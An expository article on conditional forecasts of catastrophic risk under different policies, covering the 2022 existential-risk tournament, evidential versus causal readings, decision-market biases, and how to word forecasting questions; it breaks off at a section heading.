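# Conditional forecasts of catastrophic and existential risk under different policies

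## What a conditional risk forecast is

A conditional risk forecast is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is if some condition holds. The condition that most interests a government or a funder is the adoption of a policy. For example, a forecaster might estimate how likely a human-caused epidemic is in 2028 if the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, and how likely it is if the law does not. The concern is that someone could buy the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen and assemble it. Experts in biosecurity and biology and skilled generalist forecasters answered a version of this question for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a paper by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them.

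The question has an outcome, a condition and a deadline. In the institute's study, the outcome was a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, the condition was the screening law, and the deadline was the end of 2028. The answer is two probabilities, one for a world with the law and one for a world without it. These are P(C | A) and P(C | not A), where C is the catastrophe, A is the adoption of the policy, and the bar means "given".

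Some conditional forecasts have a condition that is not a policy. The institute also asked its participants to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. That condition is a technical capability, which a government cannot enact, but a government can use the forecast to decide what to watch for. The term "policy conditional" covers only forecasts whose condition is the adoption of a policy.

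### Baseline, relative and absolute risk

The baseline risk, P(C), is the probability that a forecaster gives to the catastrophe with no condition imposed. It already contains a guess about the policy, because it is an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of adoption:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk at 5% without a policy and 3.75% with it, and thinks adoption is 40% likely. Her baseline is then 0.4 × 3.75% + 0.6 × 5%, or 4.5%. If she thought adoption very unlikely, her baseline would be almost the same as the risk without the policy, and one can treat the two as equal to simplify the arithmetic.

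Relative risk is the risk with the policy divided by the risk without it. Here it is 3.75% / 5% = 0.75, a reduction of 25%. Absolute risk reduction is the risk without the policy minus the risk with it, here 1.25 percentage points. If the baseline were 1% and the relative risk were the same, the policy would lower the risk to 0.75%, an absolute reduction of only 0.25 points. The policy "cuts the risk by a quarter" in both cases, but it prevents five times as much expected harm in the first.

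Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend measuring risk reduction in absolute terms when setting priorities. They point out that halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 is worth more than halving a threat of 1 in 100,000. The first lowers risk by 0.05 percentage points and the second by 0.0005. Relative risk is still useful because people who disagree about the size of a danger may agree about the proportion by which a policy would reduce it. Readers can then apply that proportion to their own baseline. This assumes that the policy works equally well whatever the baseline, which may not be true. For example, a screening law may stop amateurs but do little against a state laboratory.

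### Catastrophic and existential outcomes

An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. A lesser catastrophe kills a great many people but leaves survivors who can rebuild. Researchers do not agree on how many deaths make an event catastrophic. They have used thresholds of 100,000 deaths in the study of DNA screening, 10 million in work on nuclear war, and a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, in a large 2022 tournament. Definitions of the worst outcomes also vary. Some forecasters estimate the chance that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive, while others estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses its potential, which could happen with billions still living.

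Percentages from different studies should not be compared directly. Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, collects published estimates of the gravest biological risks and warns that they cover different outcomes. The philosopher Toby Ord gave 3.3% in 2020 for an existential catastrophe by 2120. Sandberg and Bostrom gave 2.05% in 2008 for human extinction by 2100. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave 0.17% in 2021 for the loss of more than 95% of the population by 2100. The estimates differ partly because the forecasters disagree about biology and partly because they answered different questions. How much each contributes cannot be determined from the figures alone.

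### Judgmental forecasting

Human extinction has never happened, so forecasters can't calculate its probability from a past rate. Estimates of such risks come from judgmental forecasting, in which people state probabilities based on their own reasoning and whatever evidence they can find. When there are past cases to count, they often start from that count and adjust it.

The participants are usually superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, most of it on questions that resolved within about two years. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the field, regardless of their forecasting record. An expert may see a mechanism that a generalist would miss. Superforecasters' probabilities have tended to match outcomes on questions such as elections and wars a few months away, but whether that skill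 carries over to forecasts for 2100 is an open question.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest early attempt to collect such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers recruited the experts through advertising, existential-risk organisations, university departments and research laboratories. Rose Hadshar, in the institute's account of the AI forecasts, describes a four-stage process that included working alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. Each team wrote up the strongest argument for its median forecast, the plausible cases for higher and lower forecasts, and the remaining disagreements. The organisers paid participants for persuasion as well as accuracy.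 In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), they asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction.

Participants gave their overall probabilities, without assuming any particular policy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war.

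The biological questions show how much the choice of outcome matters, because the same groups answered at several thresholds. These are the medians for 2100, as Williams gives them:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
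| Natural pathogen kills over 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

For engineered pathogens, the experts' estimate is about two and a half times the superforecasters' at the lowest threshold and a hundred times theirs at extinction. For natural pathogens, the experts' estimate is higher than the superforecasters' for killing 1% of humanity and very slightly lower for 10%. Only 14 participants counted as biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, which supplied the figures for 10% and for extinction. The organisers had kept those questions out of the main tournament, and asked for no written reasons, because they feared that discussing how a pathogen might kill everyone could itself be dangerous.

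A forecast also depends on its deadline. Several teams started from a historical rate of about 0.3% a year for natural pathogens that kill over 1% of humanity, which would give a probability of 20% or more by 2100. Most forecasters gave much lower probabilities, citing modern medicine. For engineered pathogens, the economics paper *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's medians for different dates into yearly rates. The experts' rate is 0.18% a year up to 2030, 0.35% from then until 2050, and 0.05% for the rest of the century. If those rates reflect what the experts believed, most of the danger they saw by 2100 falls before 2050, and a policy that took thirty years to work would come too late to reduce it. The conversion is rough, since a difference between two group medians need not match any one person's view.

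Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in the persuasion stages, which were meant to bring the groups together through argument. The discussion lasted four months, with rewards for the best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassment over a wrong forecast is far in the future. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

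Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave a plainer explanation. They said that written comment threads were a poor place to argue and that the work was tiring. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A later study suggests that more engagement would not have been enough. Karger, the institute's research director, described it in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Twenty-two people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question and came to understand one another's arguments well. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute reports that a gap of roughly 20 percentage points remained, and that learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions the group could devise would be expected to narrow it by about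 one point.

Selection may have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports overall parity in accuracy between the two groups on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy has not settled which group to believe.

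### From the level of risk to the choice of policy

Karger argues for such unconditional estimates because policy debates already rest on unstated ones. Legislators who hold hearings on AI assume that the risk is large enough to deserve their time, but seldom say how large. Published estimates give people something to disagree with. He compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. He also warns that researchers do not yet know how to elicit very small probabilities well, so the estimated levels of risk may be too high or too low.

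Even with a perfectly accurate estimate of the risk, a government would not know which policies would reduce it. Two forecasters might both put the risk of some catastrophe at 2% for different reasons. The first thinks that the risk is 5% without a certain law and 1% with it, and that the law has a 75% chance of passing (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%). The second thinks that the risk is 2% whether or not the law passes. Their forecasts in the tournament would have been identical. But the first thinks the law would cut the risk by four percentage points, so she should be alarmed if it begins to fail in parliament, while the second has no reason to care. Williams lists as a limitation of the XPT that participants had to make their own assumptions about which policies governments would adopt. She suggests asking for risk estimates conditional on different policies.

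Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had set out a programme with that aim in March 2022, a few months before the tournament began. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock is a University of Pennsylvania psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters. They argue that older tournaments reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon, whereas policy-makers want to know what they should do now. They propose that tournaments also reward good questions, helpful explanations and sound estimates of policies' effects. When outcomes won't be known in time to score forecasts, they propose reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group.

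For its questions, the proposal relies on "conditional trees", diagrams that split a distant outcome according to nearer events. Each branching event has an evidence ratio, which is the gap between the average forecast if the event happens and the average forecast if it does not, divided by the typical spread of opinion within each branch. In an illustration with made-up numbers, forecasters give a 45% chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 if AI does well on a test of software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it does badly. A baseball result makes no difference to the same forecast, so its ratio is close to zero. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to AI risk, using 75 questions drawn from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. A good tree shows which events should change a forecaster's mind, but a government could not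 bring about most of those events by decree.

To compare policies, the authors propose "risk-mitigation tournaments", in which teams forecast an outcome with and without each policy. Dividing each policy's absolute risk reduction by its cost gives a ranking, but this ranking can mislead a buyer with a fixed budget. In their example, a $1 million policy cuts a risk by 1%, a $100 million policy by 2% and a $1 billion policy by 5%. The $1 million policy reduces risk most per dollar, but a government with $100 million to spend on a single policy should choose the $100 million one.

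They also guess how much the whole programme might reduce risk. In their example, engineered or natural disease has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, and a policy chosen on ordinary expert advice would lower this to 8%. They assume that their four improvements multiply this reduction by 1.2, 1.25, 1.1 and 1.3, which increases it from 2 percentage points to about 4.3 and lowers the risk to 5.7%. They call these effect sizes guesswork and acknowledge that a badly built tree could make the advice worse, so the estimate is best read as what they hoped for.

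Their wording of the policy question has stayed in use longer than the arithmetic. Forecasters suppose that a government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else held constant, and compare the result with a world without the policy. This way, they don't have to guess whether politicians would act in time. The authors observe that a steep carbon tax could look useless in an ordinary conditional forecast merely because no legislature would pass one until Florida had flooded.

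## The effect of a policy and what its adoption reveals

A forecaster who takes the carbon tax as a sign of the flood raises her estimate of the damage, even if she expects the tax to reduce emissions. Her estimate combines the tax's effect with what its adoption reveals about the world.

On the evidential reading of a conditional question, the forecaster treats the policy's adoption as evidence about the world. She considers what sort of world would adopt the policy and estimates how dangerous that world would be, which gives the ordinary conditional probability, P(C | A). On the causal reading, she imagines that someone intervenes to adopt the policy, leaving everything that came before unchanged, and she estimates what follows. Statisticians write this as P(C | do(A)), using notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced.

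The two numbers can differ widely. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a medical example. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only slightly, if at all. A government considering a policy is like someone deciding whether to take vitamin D. Its decision cannot change whatever made other governments safe or unsafe, so it needs P(C | do(A)).

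The evidential reading suits people who will observe events without influencing them. A civil-defence planner who learns that two rivals have signed a treaty should use everything she can infer from the signing when she decides how many shelters to maintain. The reading also suits conditional trees and similar methods, such as Molly's in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), because an event can be evidence about an outcome without causing it.

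### A treaty between two powers

Suppose relations between two nuclear powers are equally likely to be good or bad, and outside forecasters cannot tell which. Without a treaty, the risk of a catastrophe is 1% if relations are good and 9% if they are bad. An arms-control treaty would cut the risk by a fifth in either case, to 0.8% or 7.2%.

For the causal reading, a forecaster ignores how the treaty came about. She averages 0.8% and 7.2% to get a risk of 4% with the treaty, and 1% and 9% to get 5% without it. The relative risk is 0.8, which is the true effect.

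For the evidential reading, she must also consider how likely the powers are to sign. Suppose the probability is 60% if relations are good and 10% if they are bad. Among 200 such pairs of powers, 100 on good terms and 100 on bad terms, 60 of the pairs on good terms and 10 of those on bad terms would sign. The expected number of catastrophes among these 70 pairs is 60 × 0.8% + 10 × 7.2% = 1.2, so the risk given a treaty is 1.2 / 70, or about 1.7%. The other 130 pairs, 40 on good terms and 90 on bad terms, have 40 × 1% + 90 × 9% = 8.5 expected catastrophes, so the risk without a treaty is about 6.5%. The treaty appears to cut the risk by 74%.

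The adoption rates would be swapped if the treaty were an emergency measure that rivals sign after a scare. Ten pairs on good terms would sign, and 60 on bad terms. The same arithmetic gives a risk of about 6.3% with the treaty and 3.5% without it, so the treaty looks harmful even though it makes everyone safer.

| | Risk with treaty | Risk without treaty | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reading | 4.0% | 5.0% | 20% lower |
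| Evidential reading, powers sign mostly when relations are good | 1.7% | 6.5% | 74% lower |
| Evidential reading, powers sign mostly when relations are bad | 6.3% | 3.5% | 82% higher |

Most of the 74% difference in risk reflects what signing reveals about the powers' relations. If the treaty had no effect, the 70 signatories would face a risk of about 2.1%, which is still 67% below the risk of the others. The distortion disappears only if the powers are equally likely to sign whatever their relations. P(C | A) and P(C | do(A)) are then both 4%.

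The averaging formula for the baseline risk holds for evidential forecasts but need not hold for causal ones. In the case where friendly powers sign, 35% of pairs have a treaty, and the evidential forecasts give 0.35 × 1.7% + 0.65 × 6.5%, which is the true baseline of 4.85%. The causal forecasts, weighted the same way, give 4.65%. An organiser who asks participants to revise their answers until they average to the baseline therefore pushes them towards the evidential reading, even if the forecasts are meant to be causal.

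### Choosing policies by market prices

The difference matters most when a government commits to acting on the forecasts. In *Conditional Markets*, a 2002 set of slides, the economist Robin Hanson uses the example of a troop movement. Some traders bet on whether there will be a war if the United States moves its troops, and others bet on whether there will be one if it does not. The organisers refund the bets in the market whose condition is not met. The government compares the two prices and picks the safer action. Such a set of markets is called a decision market, and Hanson calls a government that chooses its policies this way a "futarchy".

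*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) looks at a real market, where people traded with internet points. In 2022 its price implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine. There was no market for the opposite condition, but other prices put the overall chance of a launch at 6% and of a declaration at 5%. The chance of a declaration followed by a launch was therefore 0.05 × 18%, or 0.9%. That leaves 5.1% for a launch without a declaration, and dividing by the 95% chance of no declaration gives 5.4%. By these prices, a launch was 3.3 times as likely with the no-fly zone as without it.

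Clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft might explain all of that ratio, and Dynomight thinks they probably do. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might also send tanks. The prices would be the same under either explanation. Requiring the decision to come well before the outcome would rule out the outcome causing the decision, but it would not solve this problem, because the leaders' temperament precedes both.

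Dynomight argues that binding the government to follow the prices, in order to remove hidden motives, would still leave a bias, because other traders' bids carry information too. Suppose you think a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. You would pay about 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. Now suppose the seller will first have the coin scanned, and will refund you unless the scan shows that it lands heads more than half the time. The contract is then worth at least 50 cents to you, because you get your money back if the coin fails the scan. A market that cancels bets when the price is low works like a less reliable scanner, because a bet is more likely to stand if better-informed traders have found that the coin favors heads.

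This can even put the options in the wrong order. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. A trader who expects others to discover which kind of coin B is should pay more for it than for coin A, although it is slightly less likely to land heads. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and he will get his money back.

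Bolton Bailey turned this puzzle into an experiment, which Hanson discusses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Participants knew they would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Until then, they bid its price far above coin A's, as Dynomight had predicted. By the close, the prices matched the coins' real chances.

In a comment on Dynomight's essay, So8res objects that the refund protects a trader only if his own bid does not decide which coin is flipped. A trader who pushes coin B into the lead causes the organisers to flip it, and has then overpaid for a 59% chance. So8res concludes that the best option should still end up with the highest price, even if traders inflate the prices of options that look unlikely to be chosen. Dynomight accepts that someone who knows she is the last bidder has a reason to bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last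 moment to bid. Even if So8res is right, a funder needs more than a correct ranking, because comparing a policy's benefit with its cost requires knowing how much the policy reduces the risk.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule solves the problem as long as the organisers cancel all bets on a policy whose price is too low. In the treaty example, two traders might agree about the risk in cases where the powers would sign, but disagree about how well the treaty would have worked in cases where they refuse. Bets on the treaty are void whenever the powers refuse, so both traders will pay the same price under any payout rule, even though they disagree about P(C | do(A)).

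### Remedies for decision markets

Hanson agrees that the two kinds of estimate can differ, and says he has discussed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since 1999. In his view, it arises only when new information arrives after traders set the price and before someone decides. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he constructs a case in which a board knows exactly what its company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while speculators know only a range of possibilities. The speculators' prices favour keeping the chief executive, even though dismissal would be the better choice given what the speculators know. Hanson designed this as a worst case, and argues from a range of other cases that such reversals are rare.

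His main remedies are to announce when the decision will be made, and either to let insiders trade or to publish what they know. In the treaty example, an announcement alone achieves nothing. A minute before the signing, traders who cannot tell whether relations are good will still set prices of 1.7% and 6.5%, as they would have a year earlier. But once diplomats have traded on what they know, the prices are either 0.8% and 1% or 7.2% and 9%, and both pairs correctly show the treaty cutting the risk by 20%. This works because, in the example, only the state of relations affects both the decision to sign and the risk. In practice, a government would have to let its negotiators bet on a nuclear treaty or disclose its private view of a rival, and the rival would have to do the same.

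The success of this remedy clears up a puzzle about the two readings, which share their names with two theories of rational choice. A commenter on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, observes that evidential and causal decision theory agree about everyday choices and disagree only about contrived ones, whereas evidential and causal markets disagree all the time. The likely reason is that someone making an everyday choice already knows her own reasons and so learns little from her decision, while outside forecasters learn about those reasons from it.

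Suppose next that both powers promise to sign whenever the price of a catastrophe is lower with the treaty. If no trader knows anything about relations between them, the prices should be 4% with the treaty and 5% without it, and the powers sign. But once everyone expects them to sign, traders also expect refunds on their bets about a world without the treaty. Nobody would lose money if that price were wrong, so it might stay at 9%. The powers would still make the right decision, but anyone who treated the prices as accurate estimates of risk would think that the treaty cut the risk by 56%. The powers would also sign a bad treaty that raised the risk to 6%, because 6% is still lower than 9%. Traders could prevent this only by pushing the price without the treaty below 6%. The powers would then not sign, and those bets would be settled instead of refunded.

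A government may also be unable to make the promise, because it can commit itself to offering a treaty but the other side has to accept. Readers of *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* point out that these schemes work only for people who agree to take part, and that the effect of attempting something difficult differs from the effect of succeeding. P(C | do(offer the treaty)) may be the more useful number for a government anyway, because it controls the offer and not the acceptance.

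If the date of a decision is uncertain, Hanson would split the decision into a series of decisions, each with waiting as a third option. That removes the risk that information will arrive after the market sets a price but before the decision is made, though traders would still lack the information that the diplomats already have.

Random decisions are the most reliable remedy. Hanson suggested in 2006 that a decision-maker could roll two dice and, if both show one, let a coin flip decide the policy. Dynomight describes a similar rule with a 20-sided die. If the roll is 1 to 19, the organisers refund all bets and the government is free to choose, and may follow the prices. If the roll is 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. Traders then care only about cases in which a coin decided, where they can infer nothing about relations from a signature. The prices are 4% and 5% regardless of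 the adoption rates in other cases.

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* lowers the chance of a random decision to 1 in 1,000. Few people would research a bet that is void 99.9% of the time, so a sponsor who wanted to spend $10,000 on attracting traders would promise them $10 million if the decision is random. An insurer might take on that promise for about $10,010. Some readers reply that traders would still have to tie up money that could be earning interest elsewhere. Others fear that a manipulator could distort such prices cheaply.

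However small the chance of a random decision, the government must be willing to carry it out. Dynomight hopes that NATO will never decide whether to impose a no-fly zone by coin toss. Hanson proposes that the government randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted, since rejecting a good change usually does less harm than imposing a bad one.

In the treaty example, the result of this version depends on how the organisers settle the bets. If they pool the random refusals with all the others, the risk without a treaty falls only from 6.5% to 6.4%, and the apparent cut is still 73%. If they count bets on the world without a treaty only when the refusal was random, the risk without a treaty is about 2.1%. Those refusals come from the same mixture of pairs as the signatures, six on good terms for every one on bad terms. The risk for the signatories is 1.7%, a cut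 of exactly 20% before rounding. With the adoption rates swapped, the risk is 7.9% without a treaty and 6.3% with one, again a cut of 20%. The absolute reductions, 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points, describe only the powers that would have signed and should not be applied to all of them.

A very close vote can make the choice of policy nearly random without anyone deliberately randomizing it. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the vote is nearly tied, and a treaty that passes or fails in a legislature by one vote is a similar case. Dynomight cautions that a close result can have effects of its own, such as riots over a disputed count.

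The last remedy is to split the question according to whatever causes both the policy and the catastrophe. Traders would bet on the risk with and without the treaty when relations are good, and again when they are bad. That would recover all four numbers in the example. Dynomight mentions the approach without recommending it, because the organisers have to find every such common cause and measure it properly. They would also have to judge relations before the signing, because if the treaty improves relations, a later judgement would hide part of its effect.

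### Telling forecasters to ignore the news

A survey has no prices to distort, so its organisers can ask directly for a policy's causal effect. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts and superforecasters how various policies would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and told them to consider only each policy's causal effects. Their example was an arms-control agreement between the United States and Russia. Participants should take into account that the agreement might reduce the number of weapons available, but ignore that it might be a sign of better relations.

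The survey included a treaty of this kind, a successor to the New START agreement, and the median estimate among the 25 experts who judged it was a 20% cut in risk. A cut that modest could be a purely causal estimate. But an expert who thinks such a treaty has no effect could give the same answer. If she thinks friendly powers are the most likely to sign it, at the rates in the example, taking full account of a signature would lower her forecast from 5% to 2.1%. If she tried to ignore what the signature revealed, but her forecast still moved slightly more than a third of that distance, she would answer 4%, which is a 20% cut. We could not tell from that number alone whether she had followed the instruction and believed in the treaty.

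Events will not distinguish the two views either. If the two countries sign and no catastrophe follows, that fits both. Even a long record of treaties would be misleading, because it would show the rates of catastrophe among powers that chose to sign and powers that chose not to, which in the example are 1.7% and 6.5%. Someone who followed the instruction perfectly and answered 4% and 5% would appear less accurate than someone who ignored it, so an organiser who pays for accuracy against such a record is paying people to ignore the instruction.

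Williams and colleagues also compared each policy with the participant's unconditional forecast, which distorts the result because that forecast already allows for the chance of adoption. In the treaty example, a forecaster who follows the instructions would compare 4% with a baseline of 4.85% and report a cut of 18%. With the swapped adoption rates, she would report only 10%, because the treaty is already likely in the cases where it prevents most harm and the baseline falls to 4.45%. Asking for the risk if governments adopt the policy and the risk if they do not, both on the causal reading, would avoid this error. The error is small when adoption is unlikely, as it was for most policies in the survey.

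In discussing the study's limitations, Williams and colleagues do not address whether participants could follow the instruction, but the study allows a rough check. In an earlier survey, the same people had forecast the risk conditional on various events, including new agreements to limit warheads or launchers. The description of that survey mentions no instruction to set aside what an event would reveal. If the instruction works, people who think that agreements are a sign of good relations should have attributed a larger effect to an agreement in the earlier survey than to the treaty when it was presented as a policy. The check would be imperfect because the earlier question covered a wider range of agreements.

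Some earlier answers suggest that participants gave little weight to such signs even when free to use them. The median participant would not have changed her forecast on learning that rival powers had held a summit, even though a summit might seem a good sign for their relations. She may not have seen the summit as new information, or she may have reasoned that rivals also hold summits when relations are dangerously bad.

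Experiments on related problems have had mixed results. In *What you see*, the economist Benjamin Enke investigates why people misjudge filtered information. His participants knew exactly how a computer generated the information, and he paid them for accurate estimates. He considers the explanation that the filter does not come to mind. A forecaster who never wonders why a government adopted a policy would likewise give a roughly causal answer without being instructed to. But traders in Bailey's coin market responded strongly to what other people's actions would reveal. They had explicit rules and a reason to exploit them, which survey participants usually lack.

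Neither experiment tested an instruction to ignore the news. Organisers could easily test one by giving it to a random half of their forecasters and asking everyone about two policies, an arms treaty and a measure that governments adopt by lot. An effective instruction would change the answers about the treaty but not those about the measure adopted by lot. Forecasters could also work through an invented case with known probabilities, like the treaty above, in which 4% is right and 1.7% is wrong. Correct answers would show that they understood the distinction, though not that they could apply it to Russia.

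A safer approach is to ask for the parts of the calculation separately. A forecaster can state how likely relations are to be good, then estimate the risk with and without the treaty, both for good relations and for bad. The organiser averages these estimates using the same chance of good relations for both policies, which removes the effect of what adoption reveals about relations. The forecaster no longer has to ignore that signal herself, but she and the organiser still have to identify the factors that affect both adoption and risk, as they would in a market.

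### Which policy the forecaster has in mind

Forecasters estimating a policy's effect also need to know the policy's details. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators monitor forecasts of the danger from AI companies' current plans. He accepts that forecasts of how different regulations would change the danger are in principle more relevant to decisions, but he expects them to depend heavily on the regulations' details. He therefore prefers forecasts of the risk under current plans, which can show that some action is necessary but not which action.

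In one of his examples, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future model without extra biosecurity safeguards, and the outcome is a biological incident that kills at least a million people. He also requires that access to the model contributed substantially to the incident. This excludes epidemics unrelated to the model, but the forecast still doesn't isolate the effect of the release. A company that would release such a model without safeguards may be careless in other ways, and a forecaster who treats the release as evidence about the company will include that carelessness in her estimate.

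Vague wording can bring the same problem back into a policy question. "An arms-control treaty" might mean one with inspections that cuts the risk by 20%, or a declaration that does almost nothing. Powers on good terms are more likely to agree to inspections, so a forecaster who is told only that they signed a treaty will use her view of their relations to guess which kind it was. She has to do this even if she is trying to follow the causal instruction to ignore the circumstances of adoption and consider only the treaty's effects. Stating the terms removes the need to guess, though Abaluck is right that specific policies make for narrower forecasts, since an estimate for a treaty with inspections is of little use for one without them.

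## Wording the question and eliciting small probabilities

An organiser must settle more than the policy's terms before anyone can answer a conditional question. Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, exchanges where people bet on events, and lists five components that every question must specify. The table shows his OpenAI example in full, beside an invented question about a law on DNA screening.

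| Component | Abaluck's example | Invented screening question |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | From January 1, 2028, every company selling synthetic DNA in the country must check its customers and orders, with yearly audits and fines |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people |
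| Horizon | By June 1, 2029 | Between January 1, 2028 and December 31, 2030 |
| Scope | Deaths anywhere in the world | Deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially | None required; the epidemic counts whatever the source of the pathogen |

Even a question this detailed can leave gaps. Abaluck gives three examples of enhanced safeguards: training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking who is asking, and limiting access by tier. If OpenAI adopted two of the three, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether the condition held. The length of the risk period also depends on the release date. Attackers would have more than two years to use the model before the question closed if OpenAI released it in January 2027, but only one year if it waited until May 31, 2028. Counting twelve months from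 the release would fix this.

Abaluck's causal role contains two tests, whether GPT-7 contributed substantially and whether the incident would have happened without it, and these can give different answers. If attackers relied on GPT-7 but could have managed with a rival's model, GPT-7 contributed substantially, yet the incident would have happened anyway. For a policy question, it is usually better to count every epidemic and compare the worlds with and without the policy. A screening law might lead an attacker to steal a pathogen from a laboratory instead of ordering its DNA. If the organiser counted only epidemics that began with purchased DNA, the law would appear to have prevented an attack that it had only diverted.

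Many questions are much looser than these. Suppose an organiser asks only how likely an epidemic is "if screening becomes mandatory". Two forecasters agree that perfect screening of every order would halve the risk. One imagines a law that achieves this, and answers that it would cut the risk by 50%. The other assumes that the law covers sellers of 60% of the DNA, that half of them comply, and that it takes effect halfway through the period. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, the cut is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. Even that may be too high, because an attacker can look for a seller who doesn't screen. A reader who sees only the two answers could mistake the forecasters' different assumptions about the law for a disagreement about biology.

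The question also needs to describe the world without the law. If most sellers would screen voluntarily, the law adds little, and a forecaster who compares it with a world of no screening will overestimate its effect.

Outcomes and deadlines cause similar trouble. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) asked experts how a crisis might lead to nuclear war. They counted any detonation outside a state's own territory as nuclear use. This definition includes both a Russian test above the Kara Sea and a strike on Kyiv, but excludes a nuclear strike by a country against an invading army on its own soil. They chose a broad definition because a narrower one could be disputed. For example, a "test" high over international waters could damage the electronics of nearby warships without killing anyone. But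 their participants generally thought that nuclear use was most likely to begin with a test or demonstration, so a minister who hears the resulting probability may mistake it for the probability of an attack on a city.

The questions set no deadline except the end of the crisis. Some nuclear experts expected events to move so fast that a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers. The professional forecasters mostly expected a slower crisis and indicated that a one-year limit would have lowered their answers. Two people who gave the same probability might therefore have disagreed about the risk over the next twelve months.

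Wording can change what a percentage measures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel on AI what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" best described AI progress. A critic of the survey points out that the institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a forecaster who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as one who sees a 60% chance that the whole panel will.

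No organiser can specify every detail of a question, and even websites that employ people to write forecasting questions often have to annul them. Kwong and colleagues deliberately left open which parties would govern the United States and its allies. They told participants to estimate the risk under each party, multiply it by that party's chance of holding power, and add the results. This is a sensible way to handle an unspecified detail, provided the organiser also collects the separate estimates, so that readers can distinguish disagreement about an election from disagreement about nuclear war.

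### Ways of asking for the number

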